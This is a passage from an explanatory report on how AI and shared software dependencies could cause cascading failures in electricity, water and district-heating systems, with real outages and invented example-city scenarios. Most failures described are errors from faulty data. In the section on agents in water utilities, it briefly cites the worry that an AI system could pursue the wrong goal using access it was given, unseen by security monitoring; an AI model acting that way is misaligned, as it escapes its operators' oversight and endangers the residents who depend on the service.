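*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025), a study from the Fraunhofer FOKUS institute in Berlin, describes how this could happen in a smart grid, an electricity network in which software agents trade power for homes, suppliers and small generators. Several trading agents treat a favourable forecast for renewable energy as a signal to buy, and their orders push the price up slightly. Other agents, which follow price trends, then buy as well, and trade news about the rising price attracts more buyers. The price keeps moving further from what the electricity costs to produce until something breaks the trend, such as the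 sudden loss of a large power plant, and the price falls sharply.

Each purchase is reasonable on its own, but the loop connecting them is dangerous. The researchers note that real trading agents may have rules for leaving such a market, but that even a short spell of copying could destabilise it. They support the mechanism with earlier research on herding in energy markets during oil-price swings and financial crises. The smart-grid sequence is a hypothetical scenario, not a simulation or a recorded incident, and it ends in volatile prices rather than overloaded cables.

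A simpler case in the example city shows how a shared signal could overload the network itself. Suppose 10,000 households let an agent charge their electric cars overnight as cheaply as possible, each car draws 7 kilowatts, and each needs two hours. The price drops at 1 a.m. If the agents spread the charging evenly over eight hours, the cars draw 17.5 megawatts. If they all start at 1 a.m., they draw 70. A local network with 40 megawatts to spare could supply the first load easily, and the second would trip its protective switches. (All of these figures are invented.)

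Testing one agent would not reveal this problem, because one car charging at 1 a.m. is harmless. Using a different AI model in every home would not help either, since any competent model would find the cheapest hour. The beta factor describes such a case badly because it splits the failures of individual parts into private and shared ones, and here no part has failed. The network company could spread out the demand by asking each agent to wait a random time before starting, or by offering different homes different cheap hours.

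### Two outages from shared suppliers

Outages that AI did not cause give the clearest evidence of shared dependence. On 19 July 2024, a faulty software update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world. New York State officials said that the fault was not a cyberattack and that their priority was to keep the emergency phone system working. The victims, which included hospitals, airlines and banks, did not depend on one another but had all bought the same security software.

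Zonebourse's *JPMorgan déclare que la majorité des distributeurs automatiques de billets fonctionnent normalement* reports that tellers' systems were down in at least two of JPMorgan's New York branches. The branches stayed open, and customers could use cash machines or have tellers handle transactions manually. Elsewhere, recovery was slow because staff had to repair many of the crashed computers by hand. In a common-cause failure, operators also lose the help they would normally borrow, because neighbouring companies need their own technicians and the supplier has to help everyone at once.

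On 20 October 2025, a fault hit Amazon Web Services' region in northern Virginia. By Amazon's account, two copies of an automated program interfered with each other while updating the address record that other software uses to find an Amazon database. They left the record empty, so programs could not reach the database even though it was still there. Many apps and websites stopped working, including some for banking and payments, because they relied on that region, directly or through another service. The automated program was ordinary software, but an AI agent with the same permissions could also leave such a record empty.

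### The outages of 12 to 17 November 2026

Within six days, failures hit Microsoft, US air traffic control, JPMorgan Chase, United Airlines, Apple and the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence service. The official explanations differ from case to case, and the two most detailed involve neither an attack nor an out-of-control AI system. Many people had suspected a single cause, perhaps one of these two.

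Microsoft traced the outage of 12 November to a fix it began installing in July, according to a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Hidden Soft Error, Heavy Load Among 3 Factors Caused Microsoft Outage* (2026). The fix was installed on gateway servers, which pass traffic to services such as email, and contained a defect that could freeze them under load. Microsoft's tests missed the defect because they mostly used less powerful machines, and the fix ran worldwide for over three months without trouble. Microsoft keeps two gateway systems so that services can switch between them. About 15 hours before the outage, the Teams chat service moved to the second system, which also carried email. Nearly 14% of that system's capacity was already out of service, and the extra traffic exposed the defect once North America reached its daily peak.

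The servers then failed one after another. According to El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026), the system automatically moved connections from frozen servers to working ones, which then became overloaded. At the worst point, more than 80% of the North American gateway servers were not responding. A separate mechanism that should have contained the problem also failed, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (2026). The outage was both a common-cause failure and a cascade, because every server had the same defect and each one that froze added to the load on the rest. Microsoft ruled out a cyberattack and the use of AI tools.

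The next day, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped flights from departing across the United States. FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says* reports the preliminary explanation that FAA administrator Bryan Bedford gave Congress on 1 December. A technician from the contractor L3Harris was installing a router at a site in Arkansas and did not know that the fibre-optic line had a fault. When he forced the installation through, messages from a backup copper line flooded the network. The flood destabilised 17 of the FAA's 22 regional control centres, according to MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*.

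L3Harris instead blames an incompatibility between two types of router, made worse by the recent change from copper to fibre. The company says it has asked the router manufacturer, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, to change the software. Hewlett Packard Enterprise said it had received no such request, according to Travel Noire's *FAA Reveals How A Technology Failure In Arkansas Grounded Flights Nationwide* (2026). The Transportation Secretary, Sean Duffy, has asked for an independent investigation. The accounts differ on who was at fault, but none attributes the failure to AI.

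Less is known about the others. JPMorgan Chase attributed its trouble on 16 November to a software bug in its own hardware systems. An FBI official told Fox Business that the bug came from a software release the bank had made that morning, according to Outlook India's *JPMorgan Chase Outage*. Customers of other banks also saw delays. The Business Times' *JPMorgan Chase bank reports 'software bug' is disrupting transactions* carried a statement from JPMorgan that this could happen only where those banks were party to a transaction with it. If so, the delays at the other banks were a small cascade and did not require a shared flaw.

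Apple blamed its 17 November outage on an internal update but did not specify which system it had updated, according to IBTimes UK's *Apple Blames Internal Update After Outage Hits iCloud and Apple Pay*. The NSA described its own failure that day as a temporary problem during routine maintenance.

Senator Mark Warner of Virginia, vice-chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, has made the best-known argument linking AI to outages. He says AI tools now find security flaws so quickly that companies and agencies must install many fixes, often all at once, on systems that weren't designed for that pace. In WTVR's *Warner on recent tech outages*, he compares the flaws to leaking pipes, with 100 leaks in a day where there used to be one a month. If he is right, AI caused outages indirectly by pushing many operators to make hurried changes during the same weeks, and this could happen even if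 every company used different software.

There is evidence of pressure to patch quickly. *Patching in the AI age may underlie some of the major tech outages* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the security firm Qualys counted more than 1,200 flaws that Microsoft addressed in November, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier. Yuval Itzchakov, of the company A Security, says that emergency fixes reach core systems within hours, often without full testing. The NSA's outage also fits Warner's argument. *It feels like everything is breaking, and it's not even hackers* (Mother Jones, 2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, said the agency had been patching a flaw that researchers found with heavy help from AI. The NSA's outage was the only one that anyone had publicly and explicitly tied to AI.

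The argument is weaker for the largest failures. Warner himself says the air traffic stoppage came from physical upgrades to fibre-optic lines and had nothing to do with security fixes. Microsoft's defect dates from July, months before the rush in October and November, and the company has not said that the July fix closed a security flaw. JPMorgan's software release and Apple's update could have been security patches, but neither company has said so. IANS's *US Senator says recent outages show no sign of cyberattack so far* notes that Warner's statement contained no technical findings and did not establish a common cause.

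Arguing from the timing alone, T.J. Marlin, head of Guardrail Technologies, told the Los Angeles Times (*'It's not fine'*) that pure coincidence across so many critical systems was statistically improbable, and pointed to a shared vendor, update or dependency. The newsletter writer econjared, in *All Those Glitches and the Law of Truly Large Numbers*, thinks the failures are probably a coincidence, because rare clusters will eventually occur given enough companies and enough weeks. He adds that this reasoning assumes the failures are independent, which may not be true under present conditions.

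Whether six failures in a week are surprising depends on how often such failures normally happen. Suppose 200 organisations (an invented number) are prominent enough for their outages to make national news. If each has one such outage a year, at random, about one week in five will have six or more. If each has one every four years, a week like that should come about once in 40 years. Neither side in the argument gives the true rate. News coverage also changes the rate of reported outages, because after the Microsoft and FAA failures, reporters were more likely to write about a hotel chain's booking problems.

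Reports disagree even about what Clayton thinks. Mother Jones counts him among those who believe the outages are too strange not to share a cause, while WTVR reports that he told a House committee his gut feeling was coincidence. Companies could partly settle whether the outages share a cause by publishing what they changed and why. Technology executive Eugene-Patrice Nkomba told Sunnucks (2026, *Tech outages spark fears about cyber attacks, machine learning malware*) that companies rarely disclose whether AI wrote or changed the code involved, so outsiders usually cannot tell.

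## How a wrong control decision leaves homes without safe water

A waterworks can cut its production by 40% one evening and the taps will still run the next day, because water stored in tanks makes up the difference. This gives staff time to correct a wrong decision, but it also means that households don't complain while the mistake is still easy to fix. When a bank's payment system stops, by contrast, customers notice almost at once.

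### From the river to the tap

The waterworks in Richmond, Virginia, which failed in January 2025, follows a common design. The engineering firm SEH described it in the Virginia Department of Health's *Comprehensive Waterworks Evaluation and Cost Estimate* (2025). Water from the James River stands in a basin, where the heaviest dirt sinks. Pumps lift it to the treatment plant, where operators add a coagulant, a chemical that makes fine particles clump. The clumps settle in more basins, and the water drains through filters into an underground tank called a clearwell. Pumps then send it to basins where disinfectant has time to work, and a last set of pumps sends it out to the city.

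Each step needs something different to keep going.

| Step | Power and chemicals | Data | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settling | Pumps, coagulant | Cloudiness, temperature and acidity of the river water | Adjust the dose when the river changes |
| Filtering | Valves, pumps that wash the filters | Water levels, cloudiness after each filter | Decide when to wash a filter |
| Disinfection | Dosing pumps, disinfectant | Disinfectant left in the water, time spent in the basin | Take samples, act on a bad result |
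| Pumping and storage | Large pumps | Tank levels, flow, expected demand | Choose pumps, protect the reserve |
| Delivery | Booster pumps for higher ground | Pressure in the mains | Find and repair bursts |

In a power cut, the pumps stop, but water keeps draining through the filters, and a tank on a hill keeps supplying the homes below until it is empty. Staffing also varies by time of day. Before the outage, Richmond had eight operators on the day shift and three at night, with the maintenance crew on call after hours.

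The pressure in the mains determines which homes get water. One bar lifts water about 10 metres, so the 4 bar in the example city's mains can supply roughly the twelfth floor of a building without its own pumps, before friction losses. Virginia requires at least 20 pounds per square inch (about 1.4 bar) at every customer's connection, which is enough to reach the fourth or fifth floor.

### What AI controls in waterworks today

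Several utilities use AI or live computer models only for advice. SES Water, an English company, has piloted software that forecasts demand up to 72 hours ahead from reservoir flow, the time of day and the weather. The company sees potential for the software to control operations later. SA Water in Australia feeds more than 3,000 streams of live data into a model of its network, according to Inside Water's *How AI and digital twins in water utilities are converging for impact*. Its operators test changes on the model before making them.

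At Southern Water in England, AI helps decide which alarms need attention. The company's sewer pumping stations used to raise an alarm whenever the water passed a fixed level. New software learns what is normal for each station and compares the station's readings with local rainfall, according to a Smart Water Magazine article about the supplier's product. The software doesn't operate any equipment, but it influences when a person checks a pump.

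K-water, South Korea's state water company, has gone much further at its Hwaseong plant. *K-water AI·DT Water Treatment Plant* (Shin, 2025) lists eight treatment steps that AI controls autonomously. Machine-learning models use sensor data to set valves, dosing rates and equipment schedules, and recalculate every one to five minutes. For example, one model sets the inlet valve based on the flow in and out of the plant and the level in the clearwell. To set the coagulant dose, the software sorts the incoming water into one of ten types and picks a matching model, such as one for heavy rain or one for algae.

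The models' speed is an advantage, because operators who worked from laboratory tests took more than 30 minutes to respond to a sudden change in the river, according to Shin. But K-water trained the models on only one to three years of operating data, which may not include the kind of flood or frost that comes once in 20 years.

Hwaseong still has 25 employees, who work in teams of four and play a minimal part in setting chemical doses, according to a summary published by the Tokyo Metropolitan Government. The AI systems have different levels of authority. K-water's *AI Water Treatment Plant* describes software that switches pumps on and off, and an energy system that "suggests" operating plans. Leaders of the American Water Works Association visited in November 2025, and AWWA (2025) also describes AI running the inlet valves, chemical dosing and filtration.

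Estimates of the savings differ. K-water reports reductions of more than 4% in chemical costs and 5% in electricity costs. *Hwaseong Water Treatment Plant*, a case study from the infrastructure certification scheme Blue Dot Network, reports 14% less chemical use and 10% less power. The two sets of figures may cover different periods. The case study also praises the system for removing the need for manual intervention in a crisis, but neither set of figures shows how the plant behaves when a sensor fails.

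The approach is spreading within South Korea. Shin's slides show 43 of K-water's regional plants as equipped between 2022 and 2024, and in April 2026 Busan Metropolitan City's *Mayor Park Heong-joon* (2026) announced the country's first such project at a city-run waterworks. Evidence from other countries is more limited. *Water utilities aren’t just adopting AI. They’re setting the standard* (Alexander and Edwards, 2026) counts 107 AI initiatives at utilities in five regions, but Alexander works for Xylem, which sells water technology, and the count doesn't show how much the systems may do on their own.

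### Plans for agents, and the doubts

Each predictive model at Hwaseong was built for one treatment step. Some engineers now propose AI agents that would work across departments. *Agentic AI In The Water Sector* (Dhanasekar and Moskovitz, 2026) describes a hypothetical agent at a sewage works that predicts a heavy load two hours ahead, turns up the air supply while electricity is cheap, and records its reason in the log. Dhanasekar works for the engineering firm Brown & Caldwell and Moskovitz for an industry forum on smart water networks. They would begin with a person approving every action, then let the agent act alone within narrow limits.

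An agent that manages water pressure and another that saves energy could keep overriding each other. An agent could also mistake a faulty reading for firefighters drawing water, open a valve and drain a tank. If a tank overflowed, investigators could find the command in the log but no reason for it.

Researchers disagree about how directly language models should control water systems. *WaterAdmin* (2026) argues against letting language-model agents issue pump and valve commands, partly because they respond too slowly. In its design, the agents turn local information and staff instructions into targets, such as a demand forecast, and a conventional optimisation program controls the pumps and valves. *From Rule-based to Agentic* (2026), by contrast, proposes language-model agents for controlling city drains in real time.

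Andy Bochman, a resilience specialist at the water engineering firm West Yost, concludes in *AI Guardrails #4* (Bochman, 2026) that only the best-resourced utilities should even consider experimenting with AI agents in or near their operations. The United States has about 500 large water and wastewater utilities and about 50,000 smaller ones, so he would have nearly all of them wait. His main worry is that an AI system can drift or pursue the wrong goal while using access that the utility gave it. Security monitoring is designed to detect intruders, so it would find nothing unusual.

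### Two ways people lose water

When water pressure falls, homes on high ground and upper floors can lose their supply first, and the water that still reaches people may be unsafe. Mains leak, and normally the pressure pushes water out through the cracks. When the pressure drops, dirty water from the soil can get in. In Onawa, a malfunctioning sensor drained the town's storage overnight, and Iowa DNR's *Boil advisory issued for Onawa in Monona County* told the whole town to boil its water because of this risk, even though the pressure was back.

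People can also lose safe water while the taps still run, if the utility cannot confirm that the water is safe. At the Ullrich plant in Austin, Texas, the water in one basin began to turn cloudy at about 9:30 p.m. on 4 February 2022. Austin Monitor's *Report IDs Austin Water staff missteps that preceded Feb. boil water notice* (2022) summarises the city's investigation. The senior technician on a night crew of three assumed that a pipe had broken, although the day shift's notes listed equipment trouble that explained the cloudiness. The crew spent a combined three hours looking for a break that did not exist. By 4 a.m. the filters were failing, and nobody acted until the shift changed at 7.

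Managers then shut the plant. City of Austin's *Austin Water Issues Precautionary Citywide Boil Water Notice* (2022) shows that the utility kept the taps running by raising production elsewhere, but the whole city had to boil its water. Afterwards, Austin Water set the filters to shut down automatically when the water is too cloudy, according to Wastewater Digest's *Austin Water boil water notice prompts questions*. Such a shutdown protects water quality but reduces supply, and a city with one plant and small tanks would soon lose pressure.

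A treatment works can also keep running after disinfection fails. At Craighead in Scotland in 2021, the dosing pumps lost power during the night. An operator arrived just over an hour after the alarm and found the works still running, according to *Craighead WTW Disinfection Failure*, an incident summary by the Scottish drinking water regulator, DWQR.

Households can cope with a boil-water notice much more easily than with a dry tap. Each resident of the example city needs roughly three litres of drinking water a day, which comes to 600 cubic metres, or 2% of the city's normal use. Under a notice, people can still use the rest to flush toilets and wash, and firefighters still have hydrants. But boiling helps only against germs, so a chemical fault may require an order not to drink the water at all.

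### A drifting flow meter in the example city

Suppose the example city's utility lets an AI system set production within limits, while a separate AI agent sorts alarms for the night crew. The city has one waterworks. The details below are invented, except for the city's basic figures.

On Tuesday at 10 p.m. the tanks are full, and the meter that measures water leaving the works has drifted. It shows 750 cubic metres an hour, but the city is using 1,250. The AI system treats the reading as demand and cuts production to 750, which is 60% of what the city needs. No interlock stops this, because engineers set the lower limit to allow for low demand on quiet nights.

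The tank gauges correctly show the level falling. But the flow data show as much water entering the network as leaving it, so the AI system calculates that the level should be steady. Its software is set to ignore any gauge that contradicts the flow data, on the assumption that the gauge is broken. Designers could have good reasons for such a rule, since a faulty sensor left Onawa without water. Here, though, the rule discards the only correct readings. A simple controller that starts a pump whenever the tank falls to a fixed level would have corrected the mistake by itself.

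The time until the tanks are empty is the stored water divided by the gap between use and production:

15,000 ÷ (1,250 − 750) = 30 hours

With no production at all, they would last twelve. The timeline assumes average use throughout, but in a real city use falls at night and peaks in the morning and evening.

| Time | Water in the tanks (m³) | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday, 10 p.m. | 15,000 | The AI system cuts production to 60% |
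| Wednesday, 7 a.m. | 10,500 | Taps run normally through the morning |
| Wednesday, 1 p.m. | 7,500 | A low-level alarm goes off, and the agent marks it as false |
| Wednesday, 10 p.m. | 3,000 | Booster pumps stop, and homes on high ground lose water |
| Thursday, 4 a.m. | 0 | The city has only what the works is producing |
| Thursday, 7 a.m. | 0 | Pressure collapses as people get up, and the utility issues a boil-water notice |

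The 1 p.m. alarm is the best chance to stop this, but the agent checks it against the flow data, finds that the flows balance, and concludes that the gauge is faulty. It repeats the AI system's mistake because both rely on the same meter, and would do so even if they came from different suppliers. Someone who drove to the tank and looked inside would find the fault in minutes.

At 10 p.m. on Wednesday, an interlock stops the booster pumps before they run dry. It works as designed, but it cuts off the 10,000 people on the highest ground. Without their demand, the tanks would last slightly less than an hour longer, which is too little to include in the timeline. Residents start to phone. At minus 10 °C, frozen pipes are the obvious explanation, so the night crew sends someone to look for one, much as the crew in Austin looked for a broken main.

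By 4 a.m. the hospital is drawing on its own tank, which holds enough for eight hours. If it uses 300 cubic metres a day and a road tanker carries 20, it will need 15 deliveries a day from noon. Its managers postpone planned operations to save water. The pumps in tall buildings don't help, because they draw on the same mains. Low-lying homes still get water at low pressure, but people must boil it. Homes higher up have no water for drinking or flushing toilets, and the schools close.

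At 7 a.m. a technician opens the tank hatch, and the utility takes over production from the AI system and runs the works by hand.

Noticing the fault earlier could also have gone badly. Suppose that at 1 p.m. on Wednesday the staff had discovered the faulty meter, doubted every other reading, including those for disinfectant, and stopped the works to check. The 7,500 cubic metres left in the tanks would have lasted six hours, so the city would have run out of water at 7 p.m., nine hours sooner than if nobody had noticed the fault. Unless there is a sign that the water is harmful, it would be better to keep pumping and tell people to boil their water.

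### Why the water comes back slowly

The works will reach its maximum output of 1,500 cubic metres an hour at noon on Thursday. If people use water as usual, only 250 cubic metres an hour will be left to refill the tanks, which will be half full 30 hours later. If the city persuades everyone to halve their use, 875 cubic metres an hour will be left, and the tanks will be half full by about 8:30 on Thursday evening.

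Reconnecting homes on high ground too early would drain the tanks again. South East Water faced this problem in Tunbridge Wells, in Kent, England, in January 2026, after burst pipes and power cuts. The Independent's *Water finally restored to some of 30,000 customers* reports that the company kept its booster pumps off for 36 hours so that a storage tank could fill. Homes that depended on those pumps had to wait. Meanwhile, the company sent bottled water to care homes and tankers to hospitals, according to The Independent's *Ofwat launches probe into South East Water as thousands remain without supply*.

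In the example city, crews refill the empty pipes during Thursday night. They work slowly and let out trapped air, because a sudden rush of water can burst old mains and stir up sediment. Then they open hydrants to flush each district until the water is clear and contains disinfectant again. By 6 a.m. on Friday, pressure is back to normal everywhere, 32 hours after the high ground lost water.

The boil-water notice stays in force while laboratories test the water, because any bacteria in a sample need time to grow. In Onawa, the authorities wanted two days of test results before they would call the water safe. Under the same rule, the example city's notice ends on Sunday morning if every sample passes, but one failed sample would extend it.

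### The same pattern in Kent

The closest real event was in Tunbridge Wells in July 2026, when an instrument failure briefly shut down a treatment works. The works was stable by the next day, but the tanks were still too low to pump water to some areas, mainly on higher ground. South East Water said up to 7,000 properties had weak, intermittent or no supply, in a statement quoted in UKNIP's *Thousands of Homes Left Without Water Across Kent After Treatment Works Failure*. The company did not mention AI.

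The order of events matches the scenario, from the faulty instrument to the wait for the tanks to refill. The event also supports the idea that a short fault can cause a much longer loss of supply. It provides no evidence that a wrong decision could go unnoticed for more than a day, the least certain part of the scenario, because a shutdown of the works is hard to miss.

### Richmond, January 2025

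Richmond lost its water for longer than the example city, in a failure that involved no AI. At 5:45 a.m. on 6 January 2025, during a winter storm, its treatment plant lost power. A second power line was still working, but to save money the plant ran on a single line in winter and relied on an automatic switch to change over, and the switch failed.

The pumps stopped, but water kept draining through the filters. Valves should have closed on battery power to hold it back, but the batteries were past their useful life. Operators saw water in the basement within five minutes, and five minutes later it was 1.8 metres deep. An electrician restored the power after 80 minutes, but by then the water had covered the pump motors and electrical equipment.

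The staff followed the written plan for a flooded basement, which was to connect portable pumps. Those pumps could remove about a twelfth of the water coming in. Engineers at the Virginia Department of Health concluded that nothing the staff could have done after the valves failed would have saved the equipment. They identified a lack of battery maintenance and testing as the root cause. Maintenance records described similar, smaller floods in 2021 and 2022.

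Half of the city's largest reservoir was out of use for roof repairs, which removed 13 to 14 hours of supply and left less than 12. The city issued a boil-water notice at about 4:30 that afternoon, and taps began to run dry in the evening. The plant produced a limited amount of water after 26 hours and reached full flow after 66. Pressure across the network rose back above the minimum after 75 hours, and the notice ended 48 hours later. About 230,000 residents were affected, according to WSLS's *‘Completely avoidable’* (2025).

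Some of the delay came from dependencies that nobody had thought about during normal operation. The staff first tried to restart the newer half of the plant, then realised that some of its valves needed water pressure from the network, which the outage had removed. Someone had also switched off the pumps that carry away dirty washing water, so the basement flooded again when operators began to clean the filters. The engineers estimate that each of these mistakes caused a delay of one to two hours.

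The control system's network lost contact with the controllers around the plant, and operators worked without its data for 18 hours while restarting the plant. In one passage of its web page, the Virginia Department of Health attributes the halt in production to the loss of this system. The engineers later found that the loss made the work harder but did not cause the outage.

The same page also criticises the plant for relying too much on manual operation, such as diesel generators that a person had to start, and for not having an electrician on site. The engineers calculated that an electrician could have restored power no earlier than 6:35, when water was already rising across the pump-room floor. City of Richmond (2025), summarising a separate investigation, also lists inadequate staffing and training among the underlying factors. Working batteries would have prevented the flood, though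 more staff might have shortened the recovery.

Richmond therefore supports the case for automation that works, but it also shows the risk of adding AI to a plant in poor repair. Operators told the engineers that the meters for incoming river water had been wrong for years and differed from other measurements by up to 50%, although the engineers lacked the data to confirm this. Experienced staff ignored those meters and set doses by hand. An AI system connected to the same meters would have needed someone to tell it to ignore them. The error in the example city's scenario is smaller, at 40%.

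Floodwater damaged Richmond's equipment, and the repairs took days. In the example city, pressure returns about a day after the fault is found, mainly because the works only have to be turned up again. If the AI's mistake had damaged the pumps, the example city's recovery would be more like Richmond's.

### American Water, October 2024

American Water is the largest regulated water and wastewater company in the United States and serves more than 14 million people. On 3 October 2024 it discovered intruders in its computer networks and disconnected some systems. Billing stopped, the customer website went offline and the call centre offered limited service. American Water told customers in its *IT Security FAQs* (2024) that their water was safe to drink, and that they would face no late fees or disconnections while the website was down.

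The water kept flowing, and a week later American Water (2024) announced that it was resuming billing and still had no indication that its water and wastewater facilities had been affected. This is the company's own account, given before its investigation had finished, but a loss of supply on that scale would have been hard to hide.

American Water could do without its office systems for a week because its pumps did not depend on them. A utility whose pumping schedule comes from an AI system in the business network could not disconnect that network as easily, because the AI's forecasts would stop too and the operators would have to plan the next night's pumping themselves.

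## How a control failure leaves homes without heat

When a district heating network stops on a winter morning, many people will not notice before midday, because walls, floors and furniture slowly release heat from the night before. This stored heat makes up for lost supply for a while, as tanks do in a water network, but no gauge shows how much is left.

### How district heating works

The central plant of a district heating network usually heats water to between 70 and 120 °C. It may burn gas or wood, use waste heat from a power station, or run large heat pumps. Some networks also have heat stores, which are big insulated tanks of hot water. Pumps push the hot water through insulated pipes under the streets.

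Hot water from the heating network reaches a substation in the basement of a building. There it flows along one side of a set of thin metal plates, while the building's own water flows along the other side and picks up the heat. A valve controls how much network water passes through, and a small pump sends the building's water round the radiators. The cooled network water flows back to the plant through a second pipe. Many substations heat the tap water in the same way.

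The water loses heat and pressure along the way, so customers who are far away or on high ground are the hardest to serve. The Bulgarian news site Fakti.bg (2026) describes an extreme case in Sofia, where one plant, Sofia East, supplies almost half of the network. Its water travels more than 10 kilometres, with a height difference of more than 60 metres, so it has to leave the plant much hotter and at a much higher pressure than it would on a short, flat route. The plant also has to replace any water that leaks out, and it must treat the new water first because untreated water corrodes the pipes.

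When a home has its own gas boiler or heat pump, a breakdown leaves only that home cold, and the neighbours can take the family in. But software can expose many homes to the same fault, because a manufacturer may update thousands of heat pumps in one night. AI control is also coming to these homes, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump and Underfloor Heating Control* (2026) is a case study of it.

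### What AI decides in heating networks

Danfoss, a Danish manufacturer of heating equipment, sells AI software called Leanheat. According to the company's *AI-powered solutions for a sustainable and profitable future*, the version for buildings plans each building's heating for the next 48 hours and updates the plan every hour. It uses weather forecasts, energy prices and readings from the heating system, and Danfoss says it draws on more than ten years of data from 6,000 buildings.

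HOFOR, the utility for Greater Copenhagen, uses Leanheat on the heating network itself, where the AI sets the target temperature of the water sent to customers rather than only giving advice. Danfoss says the software does this automatically and keeps the water as cool as possible without customers noticing, which reduces heat losses and costs. HOFOR chose Leanheat as its standard after a pilot that began in 2020.

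The software can also store heat in buildings. DBDH's *Digitalisation of the Danish District Heating Sector* (2023), a catalogue of industry projects, describes a trial by HOFOR and Danfoss in 29 municipal buildings, mostly day-care centres and schools. From 6 to 10 a.m., when demand across Copenhagen peaks, the software cut the heat supply by up to 20%, and heat stored in the walls made up the difference. The software replenished that heat before the next morning. The average morning peak fell by 14%.

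Gradyent, which sells software to heating companies, has so far given its system less authority at the Danish utility Envafors. The company builds a "digital twin", a computer model of the heat sources, pipes and customers that is updated with live data. Gradyent says that control-room operators will receive recommendations, and that Envafors ultimately wants to automate control of its networks. Gradyent also says that adding large heat pumps means running the network much closer to its limits, with parts that depend more on one another.

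These vendors' descriptions cover savings, not failures. Yi and Lestas (2026), in *Data-driven online control for real-time optimal economic dispatch and temperature regulation*, note that current methods often rely on forecasts and idealised models, and may perform worse when either is inaccurate. Their controller learns from live data instead of using forecasts. *Differentiable Hybrid-Action Neural Feedback Control for District Heating Networks* (2026) proposes a neural network as a controller. Such designs would remove the danger of a bad forecast, but a controller that works from live data still needs correct readings.

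### How fast a home cools

A home without heating cools quickly at first and then more slowly, as the difference between indoors and outdoors shrinks. Engineers describe this with a formula:

indoor temperature = outdoor + (starting indoor − outdoor) × exp(−t/τ)

Here t is the number of hours without heating, and exp(−t/τ) is a factor that starts at 1 and falls towards 0. The time constant τ is the number of hours it takes for the gap between indoor and outdoor temperatures to shrink to 37% of its initial size. Heavy, well-insulated buildings have a larger τ than light, draughty ones.

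*Stochastic Crew Placement for Winter Storm Restoration of Rural Distribution Feeders* (2026) uses the same formula to plan repairs after a storm has cut the electricity. It turns the formula round to calculate a "cooling deadline", the time until a home falls to a chosen temperature:

deadline = τ × ln((starting indoor − outdoor) ÷ (chosen − outdoor))

At minus 10 °C outdoors, homes that start at 21 °C have these deadlines:

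| Time constant τ | Hours to 18 °C | Hours to 16 °C | Hours to 12 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 hours | 3.1 | 5.3 | 10.3 |
| 60 hours | 6.1 | 10.6 | 20.6 |
| 100 hours | 10.2 | 17.6 | 34.3 |

How quickly an unheated home cools depends on the weather as well as the building. *Quantifying national space heating flexibility potential at high spatial resolution* (2024), a study of British homes, calculates how long they take to cool from 21 to 18 °C when it is 5 °C outside. A home with a thermal time constant (τ) of 60 hours takes about 12.5 hours, twice as long as at minus 10 °C.

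The formula leaves out sunshine, cooking and body heat, so an occupied home usually cools a little more slowly than it predicts. It also gives one temperature for the whole home, although a corner bedroom on the top floor may be several degrees colder than the living room.

The formula can also show whether AI that temporarily reduces heating uses up a building's buffer. Suppose the software cuts a home's heat by 20% for four hours at minus 10 °C, as in the Copenhagen trial, and τ is 60 hours. The home cools from 21 to 20.6 °C. If the heating then failed completely, the home would reach 16 °C about 45 minutes sooner than without the cut. This loss of buffer is small, and much smaller than when a water scheduler runs its tanks down to 30%.

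### What cold does to people and pipes

The World Health Organization (WHO, 2018) recommends keeping homes at 18 °C or above and says that older people, children and the chronically ill may need more warmth, but that the evidence is too weak to identify the exact temperature below which harm begins. In all six studies it reviewed on blood pressure, lower indoor temperatures were associated with higher blood pressure. In one Scottish study, people whose homes were below 16 °C had almost five times the odds of high blood pressure. Those people may have lived in cold homes for years, so the result doesn't measure the effect of one cold night.

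Thresholds for shorter exposure are less precise. *Thermal Performance of School Buildings* says respiratory infections become more likely below 16 °C. Temperatures below 12 °C can quickly raise blood pressure and thicken the blood. When it is minus 10 °C outside, a home with a τ of 60 hours falls below 12 °C less than a day after the heating stops.

Deaths from cold peak days after the cold begins. The UK Health Security Agency's *Cold mortality monitoring report* (2026) estimates that 2,544 deaths in England were associated with ten cold days in the winter of 2024 to 2025, with a plausible range of 1,965 to 3,131. The agency links 1,095 of the deaths to influenza, which spreads more in cold weather. The effect was strongest in people aged 85 and over. Deaths were no higher than expected on the first cold day and peaked about five days later. These figures relate to outdoor temperatures,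 and most of the people who died probably had some heating. But the delay means that a city could restore its heating and find hardly any deaths, a few days before most of them occur.

The cold can also burst pipes. Water expands by about 9% when it freezes. Ice blocks the pipe and, as it grows, squeezes the water trapped between it and a closed tap until the pipe splits. The leak often begins only when the ice melts, which may be when the heating comes back. By the formula, a home with a τ of 60 hours takes about 68 hours to reach freezing point when it is minus 10 °C outside. Pipes in outside walls, lofts and unheated stairwells freeze much earlier.

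Texas had widespread damage of this kind in February 2021, when a winter storm brought record cold and the grid operator cut power to millions of people. *Community-scale big data reveals disparate impacts of the Texas winter storm* used calls to a public helpline to trace burst pipes in Harris County, which includes Houston, and found that they were widely reported. Downer, Holland and colleagues (2025) write in *Winter Storm Uri, Mortality, and Health Care Use of Nursing Home Residents* that 14 million people had to boil their water after pipes froze and burst.

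Downer and colleagues also followed 45,439 residents of 1,174 Texas nursing homes. Weekly death rates were falling everywhere, mainly because of the new COVID-19 vaccines. They fell by 0.28 percentage points in homes that kept both power and water, but by only 0.15 in homes that lost at least one. The gap between homes that lost both and homes that kept both was 0.60 points, while losing only one made no statistically clear difference. The nursing homes reported their own outages. The study had no indoor temperatures, so it can't separate the effect of cold from other effects of the outages, such as medical devices losing power.

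### A day in May in the example city

All details of this example, here and below, are invented. In the example city, 45,000 homes with about 100,000 residents use district heating. Each substation serves 50 homes, and an AI system controls the valves in all 900 substations. Each home needs 4 kilowatts of heat to stay at 21 °C when it is minus 10 °C outside, and the homes cool with a time constant of 60 hours. The water supply works normally.

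At 4 a.m. on Wednesday, the supplier installs an update in every substation. One of its developers has left a test weather forecast in the software, for a day in May with a temperature of 17 °C. Homes don't need radiators at that temperature, so the software closes the heating valves but keeps heating the tap water.

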